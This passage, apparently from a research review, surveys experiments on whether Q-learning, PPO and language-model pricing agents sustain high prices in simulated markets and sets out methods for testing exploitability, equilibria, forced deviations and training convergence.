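In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), owners choose a type of pretrained program and a rule for how it keeps learning, and the programs then meet for a limited number of rounds. Luo and colleagues sort the programs by how well they do with their training partner and by what happens against an opponent that plays a best reply to them. Programs trained with UCB that cooperated with their training partner were often easy for a stranger to exploit, whereas some Q-learning programs kept prices high even against a best-replying opponent.

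Luo and colleagues found at least one high-price equilibrium for each kind of program they tested (Q-learning, UCB and language models) when costs were equal. Among Q-learners, high prices became less common when the interaction was short or when the programs started with pessimistic profit estimates. Unequal costs reduced them substantially. They call these outcomes collusive but found no credible threats between the pretrained programs, so the high prices don't meet the stricter definition of collusion that Calvano's group uses.

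The two studies reach different conclusions about whether independent owners would choose programs that keep prices high. This is most likely because the owners in one bear all the losses from exploration, while those in the other start with programs that have already learned to cooperate. If so, a regulator would need to know where firms get their pretrained software and whether competitors use the same supplier.

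Owners might also choose slow learning. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, analyse two memoryless gradient learners that choose between a high and a low price. The low price always earns a firm more in the current round, and both learners eventually settle on it. But the owners also care about profits earned before then, and each chooses its algorithm's learning rate.

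The result depends on whether charging the low price gains a firm more against a high-priced rival or a low-priced one. In one example, the gain is 1 against a high price and 2 against a low price. A firm that drops its price quickly therefore makes its rival drop faster too, which shortens the profitable period. If both firms start by charging the high price 90% of the time and the rival's learning rate is 1, the firm's best learning rate is about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, who give this example, prove that for some such payoffs both firms' owners choose limited learning rates in equilibrium.

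If cutting price gains more against a high-priced rival than a low-priced one, each owner always wants its software to learn faster, and there is no equilibrium unless something caps the speed. This is true of the Cournot duopoly restricted to outputs of 15 and 20, where switching to 20 gains 2 against a rival producing 15 but only 1 against a rival producing 20. In the linear pricing example, however, cutting from 1 to 2/3 gains 0.06 against a high price and 0.11 against a low one, so slow learning could raise an owner's profit. An owner can therefore deliberately keep prices high during training, even though the software has no memory and cannot make threats. But the effect is temporary, and the proof covers only two prices and exact gradients.

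### How deployment changes a language model's prices

An owner who uses a language model also decides what it sees and how often it sets a price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an influential experiment in which Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the logit duopoly for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and could see recent market data and its own short notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, but how far depended on seemingly harmless details of the instructions.

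The agents' notes mentioned price wars, and their prices tended to follow their rivals' past prices. Neither proves that the agents would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu found the same link between prices in an agent told to care only about the current round.

Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices in a market with identical goods. In the direct version, the model sets one price every round after reading a round-by-round history of recent play, including its rival's prices. In the summary version, it sees a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and gives a probability for each price, and a program draws prices from these probabilities until the next update. Two direct agents kept prices high and left buyers 15% of the available surplus. Two summary agents moved close to the one-shot equilibrium and left buyers 95% of the surplus.

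Further tests in the logit market suggest that information matters more than the form of the answer. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high, but combining probabilities with summaries, a hidden rival price and updates every 50 rounds lowered the price index to 0.13.

The summary agent earned 71–72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 rounds by undercutting the standard learners Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB. But these learners were still far from settled after so few rounds. The direct agent did worse against a learner that used its rival's price to calculate the profit from every possible price, which earned 71% of the combined profit in a single run of 300 rounds.

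The same direct agent reached the price ceiling by round 21 against a rival that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. The agent matched the rival's price from round 3 on, so both always made sales and the rival kept raising its price.

Mixed deployments can also keep prices high while splitting profits unequally. In the pair described earlier, a direct agent faced a summary agent that updated every round. When rival prices were visible, the direct agent stayed at the price ceiling late in the run, while the summary agent sometimes charged one step less and earned 66% of the profit. When the summary agent couldn't see its rival's price, it earned 71%. Either type of agent can be the low-priced firm, however. In a test with another language model, a direct agent earned 96% of the profit against an agent that set single prices from summaries.

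The mix of agents mattered even more with three firms. A market of three direct agents ended with a price of 0.26, but three-firm markets that mixed direct and summary agents ended between 0.112 and 0.118, at or near the one-shot equilibrium. These mixed-deployment results all come from single runs, so they show only what can happen.

### Four models in changing company

*Who Leads and Who Collects* has a larger data set, with 20 runs for each of 11 mixes of four small language models. Four firms compete in a logit market with a Nash price of 1.33 and a joint-profit price of 2.05. Most markets have either four copies of one model or two copies of each of two models. The table shows each model's average price over the last 50 of 200 rounds.

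| Model | Copies only | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | – | 2.09 | 1.85 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Claude | 1.91 | 2.07 | – | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.53 | – | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| GPT | 2.62 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.63 | – | 1.36 |

The price Gemini settles at depends heavily on which models it competes with. In the table, it charged 2.29 among its own copies but 1.45 in the market with one of each model. This suggests a narrower conclusion than the study's, which is that collusion is a property of the model. The study bases that conclusion on the average profit index in markets with copies only, which was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT.

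Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run, whichever firms they competed against. Both adjusted their prices often in the first 30 rounds and rarely after that. GPT kept changing its prices throughout, and prices settled in only 11 of the 100 markets that included it, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

The study argues that Gemini raises prices because it starts high and stops adjusting while prices are still high. Markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached a profit index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. But half of the runs in the market with one of each model ended near the Nash equilibrium, even though that market also included Gemini. None of the seven comparisons between mixed and single-model markets remains significant on the study's main test after correcting for the number of tests, although the drop in the market with one of each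 model is significant on another test.

Gemini also earned less than its partners when they were Claude or DeepSeek. With DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit index of 0.87. When a rival undercut a Gemini firm after round 30, the firm lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, so the difference persisted.

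### Separating an agent's traits from a group's conventions

An agent should keep a trait when it moves to another market, but leave a convention behind with the group. The DeepSeek markets contain a clear example of a convention. Four copies of the same model, with the same instructions, settled between 1.21 and 1.43 in half of the runs and between 1.6 and 2.2 in the other half, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

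An experimenter could move one firm from a market where prices settled at 1.8 into one where they settled at 1.3. If the firm keeps charging 1.8 while the others stay at 1.3, the high price has become a trait of that firm. If it soon charges 1.3, the high price was a convention of its old group. If the others rise to 1.8, the newcomer is leading the market, so the group doesn't explain the result. For language models, the experimenter should make the move both with and without the firm's notes and price history. The model's weights don't change during play, so any habit that disappears without the notes and history was stored in them.

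Rematching is harder to interpret for Q-learners, whose tables mix general habits with responses to one particular partner. When researchers rematched trained Q-learners, prices fell sharply, which suggests that much of the high price depended on the original pairing. But prices may also have fallen because the agents faced situations they had rarely seen in training. Experimenters could check for this by showing every agent the same scripted price history, such as a rival that holds 1.80, cuts to 1.60 for one round and returns. If agents respond alike despite having different training partners, the response comes from the learning rule, whereas if responses differ mainly between training groups, the partners shaped them. This test would also distinguish Tran and Yu's two high-priced agents, which charge the same price but respond differently to a cut.

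In all these tests, the experimenter should count training groups rather than individual agents, because firms that learned together aren't independent observations. Successive rounds of one market aren't independent either. In the four-model study, differences between runs accounted for 75–99% of the variation in the profit index across 50-round segments, so ten separately trained pairs give more evidence about a learning rule than a thousand rounds from one pair.

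## How to compare a learned strategy with an equilibrium

A researcher has to choose an equilibrium before comparing trained agents with it, because the repeated game has many equilibria and restricting prices or quantities to a grid can add more to the one-shot game.

### Which equilibrium?

The extra equilibria on a grid can divide profits very unequally. Suppose two firms with no costs choose whole-number quantities, and the price is 9 minus their total output. A firm that produces q against a rival producing r earns

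q × (9 − q − r)

With continuous quantities, the only equilibrium is 3 each. On the grid, a firm facing a rival that produces 4 earns 6 whether it produces 2 or 3, and a firm facing a rival that produces 2 earns 12 whether it produces 3 or 4. So (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2) are all equilibria on the grid. The price is 3 and total profit is 18 in all three, so neither a price index nor an average profit index distinguishes them, even though one firm earns twice as much as the other at (2, 4).

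The extra equilibria are fragile because they depend on ties. If the smaller firm experiments and its average output rises above 2, the larger firm does better producing 3, and the smaller firm then does better producing 3 too. An agent that has stopped experimenting may never switch to 3.

A researcher can find the equilibria by checking every pair of prices in the game as coded. Two firms with 15 possible prices each have only 225 pairs to check, so the researcher can report the whole range of equilibrium prices. This search misses equilibria in which firms randomise their prices.

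Such a list is impossible for the repeated game, because with 15 prices and a memory of one round, each firm has 15²²⁵ possible policies, a number with 265 digits. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues checked every deviation with two prices, where each firm has only 16 policies. With more prices, a researcher can still test the pair of policies that training produced. The pair is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each policy is a best reply to the other from the state where play starts. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the standard that Luo and colleagues treat as central for repeated games, if each policy is a best reply from every state, including states reached only if a firm deviates. A study should name the standard it uses, because agents often learn a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect.

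### One outcome, several strategies

Prices and profits alone aren't enough to determine whether learned strategies form an equilibrium. In the Cournot duopoly, for example, when both firms produce 15, each earns 18 a round and the profit index is 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted profits of a firm that stays at 15 total 360. The table shows what it would earn by deviating, depending on its rival's rule.

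| Rival's rule | Produce 22.5 once, then return to 15 | Best plan that starts with a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Always produce 15 | 362 | 405 |
| Produce 17 for five rounds after the other firm exceeds 15 | 357 | 372 |
| Produce 20 forever after the other firm exceeds 15 | 305 | 324 |

Against the first rival, the firm can earn 20.25 every round. The firm should stay at 15 only against the last rival, which plays grim trigger.

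The middle case is easy to misjudge because the rival's response deters a one-round deviation but not a lasting one. A firm that deviates once and goes back to 15 earns only 16.8 in each of the next five rounds, so the deviation loses money. A firm that keeps producing 21.5, its best reply to the rival's 17, earns 18.49 in every later round, which is more than its share of the cartel profit.

### Computing exploitability exactly

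Exploitability measures how much a firm could gain by switching to its best reply while its rival's policy stays fixed. In the table it is 45 against the first rival, about 12 against the second and zero against the third. Some studies report the largest gain among the players and others report the sum of the gains, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same definition.

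The calculation is exact when the rival's policy is fixed and there are few states. Let s be the last pair of prices and b(s) the price that the rival's policy then sets. The most a firm can earn from s onwards satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ profit(a, b(s)) + γ × V(a, b(s)) ]

The researcher starts with V at zero and repeatedly applies the formula to every state. With γ = 0.95, each sweep removes at least 5% of the largest remaining error, so about 270 sweeps reduce it a millionfold. A sweep over 225 states and 15 prices covers only 3,375 combinations. Exploitability in a given state is the final V minus what the firm earns from that state under its current policy.

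When a firm has several best replies to a rival's policy, they all earn the firm the same payoff but can leave the rival with different payoffs. Luo and colleagues therefore evaluate each policy against the best reply that leaves the rival worst off.

Researchers could often use this method for neural networks too. If an agent sees only the last price set by each of two firms, researchers can put those prices on a fine grid, and 200 prices per firm give a manageable 40,000 states. The method becomes impractical when agents remember many rounds or also observe stocks, demand and other firms.

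### How small is small?

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee an outcome close to the one-shot equilibrium. Suppose both Cournot firms ignore the past and produce 18.5. Switching to the best reply would raise a firm's profit by only 1.2%, even though the profit index is 0.51. Near the equilibrium, the gain from deviating grows with the square of the distance from it, while the extra profit from joint restraint grows roughly in proportion to that distance. Researchers should report exploitability alongside the profit index, and compare the gain from deviating with the difference between Nash and cartel profits.

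Exploitability also doesn't show whether a firm is producing too much or too little. When two firms produce 15 each, as a cartel would, either could gain 2.25 a round by producing more. The gain is the same at 25 each, where the price is half the Nash price, but a firm would get it by producing less. A study should therefore report whether the best reply is to produce more or less.

### Training a best-responder

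When a game has too many states to calculate a best reply, researchers train one. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does this with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, its estimates of exploitability converged to the exact values. In large games, the method learned to exploit strong agents, including one trained with the game-playing program AlphaZero.

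Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, apply the idea to a simulated electricity market. Ten generators learn with PPO to submit bids that list a price for each block of output. After training, the procedure has three steps for each generator:

1. Freeze the other nine policies and switch off their exploration.
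2. Retrain the generator against them with the same algorithm, from several random starts if possible, and keep the best result.
3. Compare the retrained policy with the old one on the same sequence of demand.

The largest gain was 1.27% and the average was 0.20%, which Xu and colleagues interpret as evidence of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The individual results are less reassuring, and the table shows them for four of the ten generators.

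| Generator | Profit with old policy | Profit after retraining | Change | Gain recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 261,890 | 261,517 | −0.14% | 0 |
| 4 | 143,990 | 140,142 | −2.67% | 0 |
| 7 | 120,578 | 121,109 | +0.44% | 0.44% |
| 9 | 201,244 | 203,792 | +1.27% | 1.27% |

A true best reply can't earn less than the old policy, because keeping the old policy is always an option. Retraining lowered profit for six of the ten generators, so the search failed to find a best reply for those six. The study recorded their gains as zero. Generator 4's loss was about twice the largest gain the procedure detected.

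Xu and colleagues' own preliminary test supports the same conclusion. In a simpler market with one learner and a known optimum, PPO with the same bidding method ended 3.3% below the maximum profit in one comparison and 4.3% below it in another. Because the procedure missed 3–4% of profit in an easier problem, it can't reliably rule out gains of 1–2% in a harder one.

When Generator 9 switched policy, total market profit rose by about 20,000, but Generator 9 received only 2,548 of that. The switch helped its rivals, as a higher price would, so its old policy had probably been too competitive.

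A weak best-responder makes any policy look like an equilibrium. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), DQN best-responders won about 1.0 unit a round against an early version of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, but only about 0.25 against later versions. The agent probably improved, but the figures alone can't rule out that its later mistakes were harder for DQN to find. The paper therefore treats its estimate of the agent's exploitability as a lower bound.

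*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces the risk of missing a weakness by using three kinds of best-responder and keeping the strongest. One is trained with REINFORCE, one is trained with PPO, and one uses a learned value function to look one step ahead. Using several methods helps only if they miss different weaknesses. Tran and Yu's undercutting rival had a weakness that neither GRPO nor PPO discovered unaided, so adding one policy-gradient method to another might not have revealed it.

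Three further precautions take little extra work. Starting one best-responder from the old policy and keeping the best version found prevents results like generator 4's. Testing the method on a rival with a known weakness shows whether it can find one. Choosing the winner on one set of demand draws and measuring its gain on another helps keep luck from pushing the estimate above the true value.

### Why two audits of Q-learning disagree

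In October 2026, two papers drew opposite conclusions from largely compatible measurements of Q-learners in the same logit duopoly. Tran and Yu concluded that the agents punish price cuts, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no working punishment scheme.

Tran and Yu trained 100 pairs for 2.5 million rounds each. When they forced one firm to make its most profitable one-round price cut, its rival cut prices by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the deviation lost money. The Q-learners in the other audit deterred one-round cuts but not the best possible plan, and they resemble the middle rival in the Cournot table.

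The two papers also define enforcement differently. Tran and Yu count any response that makes the forced deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also require the best deviation to be unprofitable. Tran and Yu's agents also cut their prices after a rival's price increase, as those in the other audit did. But Q-learners that ignored future profits showed no clear response to either a cut or an increase, so the reaction seems to depend on valuing future profits.

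A stronger test than the usual one checks for profitable deviations from every state. It relies on a standard result, the one-shot deviation principle: if a policy isn't a best reply from every state, then in some state the firm could profit by changing a single action and then returning to the policy. The agents may never normally reach that state. Against the middle rival, it occurs in the first round after the initial deviation. Producing 21.5 instead of 15 in that round gains 1.69 immediately and loses only 0.93 later, because it prolongs the rival's response by one round. A researcher who forces deviations only from the usual quantities would miss this. For tabular agents with 225 states and 15 prices, testing every state requires 3,375 calculations per firm.

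A one-round test can also err in the other direction by missing an agent that punishes only large or persistent deviations, as Tran and Yu point out.

An owner who cuts the price for a single round and then gives up would lose money, but one who retrains the software against a rival whose software stays fixed would gain. The calculated gain measures distance from equilibrium, but it doesn't predict what the owner would earn in a live market, where the rival's software might keep learning.

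### Controls for forced deviations

Language-model agents choose partly at random, so two runs of the same market can differ even if no firm deviates. Tran and Yu's tests therefore use the same random draws in the cloned market as in the original. Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and one cuts its price to 1.63 in the clone only. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the clone but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full.

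Tran and Yu check the method by comparing copies in which nobody deviates. In their asset-market tests, the rival's choices matched across copies in 94–98% of calls when they ran the model themselves, but in only 23–45% when they used OpenAI's service, which doesn't guarantee repeatable results. The mismatches add noise but no systematic error, so such tests need more repetitions.

Some response to a price cut is normal competition. In this market, a firm that maximises only its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a rival's cut, so a researcher should look for a larger response.

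Learned strategies can also be compared with those of placebo agents, which have no reason or ability to collude. Tran and Yu also simulated an asset market in which informed traders earn more if they all trade cautiously. Q-learners there moved 86% of the way from Nash to cartel behaviour. Two results suggest that this wasn't collusion. Rivals didn't react when a trader was forced to deviate, and placebo learners that ignored the future traded even more cautiously.

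A study also needs to run its test on agents known to punish, to show that the test can detect punishment. Language models explicitly told to punish responded clearly when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the market's total orders, the measured response was close to zero, so finding no punishment under those conditions is weak evidence that there was none.

The simplest control is to change the currency unit. Multiplying every price and cost by ten multiplies all profits by ten and leaves every best reply the same apart from the unit, so equilibrium play, collusive or competitive, must have the same price index in both units. The language model Qwen3-8B had an index of 1.86 in the original units and 0.98 in the new ones. An experimenter who ran only the second version might have reported nearly perfect collusion.

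Passing this test doesn't prove that agents are playing an equilibrium, since a fixed percentage markup would pass too. A trained network may also fail just because its training never included prices near 15. All three of Tran and Yu's PPO pairs that enforced high prices in the original units failed to keep them high when the units changed. Retraining in the new units would show whether the learning method depends on the scale, but the reward scale and any randomness bonus would have to change with the units.

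### When has training finished?

Stable prices or profits are weak evidence that learning has succeeded. In Xu and colleagues' single-learner market, profits settled 31–33% below the known optimum with three common ways of turning a network's output into a valid bid. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any outward sign. A learner should therefore first pass a test in a market where the researcher knows the best possible profit.

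When exploration fades over time, a rule that stops training once preferred prices are stable may do so after firms have barely tested other prices. After 2.5 million rounds of the main Q-learning experiments, each firm picks a random price in about one round in 22,000. If its preferred prices then stay the same for the next 100,000 rounds, it will have tried only four or five random prices in that time. With a fixed training length, some pairs may still be changing when training ends. Running part of the sample several times longer, and restarting exploration in some finished pairs, would test both kinds of rule.

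The researcher must also decide whether to keep the learned strategies' randomness during evaluation. Suppose buyers choose the cheaper of two identical goods. A rival that always charges 8 loses every sale to a firm charging 7.99, but if the rival's price is drawn uniformly between 7 and 9, the firm wins only about half the sales. The two versions of the rival have different best replies and different exploitability. The main result should use the version that firms would deploy, with the other reported for comparison.

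A few training runs are weak evidence, even when they all give the same result. If all three runs of an experiment end in high prices, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share of runs that end this way is 29% to 100%. Reporting every run shows when an average combines two distinct groups of runs, one competitive and one not.

Settings can also bias the result. An experimenter who adjusts the learning rate until prices match the Nash price can't then use the match as evidence that learners reach Nash. It is safer to choose the settings that bring a single learner closest to a known optimum, and then keep them fixed. Tran and Yu disclose that they reduced their learning rate and added a randomness bonus after a pilot policy collapsed. Readers need such details because small choices can determine whether an algorithm converges.

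### Building an equilibrium from trained policies

Researchers can also use training to search for an equilibrium instead of testing whatever independent learning produces. The best-known method is PSRO (policy space response oracles), which builds a growing pool of policies:

1. Start with one policy per player and simulate the payoffs.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from the pool. It may require them to randomise between policies.
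3. For each player, train a best reply to the others' equilibrium choices and add it to the pool.
4. Simulate all the new combinations and return to step 2, until new policies no longer bring a worthwhile gain.

Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, used PSRO in a simulated economy with two households, two firms, a central bank and a government. After eight cycles, each of the four types of agent had nine policies, giving 6,561 combinations. The last cycle added 2,465 of these, and the researchers simulated each combination ten times. The computation required limited how many cycles they could run. A duopoly with nine policies per firm has only 81 combinations, so PSRO is much more practical there.

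PSRO's policies had lower regret than those from independent PPO, meaning that agents had less to gain by switching. But Dwarakanath and colleagues allowed switches only to strategies that one of the two methods had produced, so they would have missed a better strategy that neither method found. The two firms also shared one policy and changed it together, so the test can't show whether one firm alone could gain by undercutting the other.

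Even a perfect search finds only one of a repeated game's many equilibria, and the starting policies influence which one. If PSRO starts with two Cournot firms that always produce 15, the first best reply is to produce 22.5 every round. No policy in the pool reacts to past play, so later best replies don't have to include threats, and the search will tend towards 20 each without testing whether threats could sustain 15. Adding grim trigger and other reactive rules to the initial pool would allow that test.

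### What a study should report

- The one-shot equilibria of the game as coded, the joint-profit benchmark, and the standard used for the repeated game.
- What agents observe and remember, and whether learning and randomness were on during evaluation.
- Prices and profits for each firm and every training run, with the number of runs.
- Exploitability, its definition and direction, and whether the best reply was exact or trained.
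- For trained best replies, every attempt, including those that earned less than the old policy.
- Responses to one-round and longer deviations, price increases as well as cuts, and results for placebo agents and known punishers.
- The stopping rule, longer runs, all the settings tried, and how the researchers chose among them.
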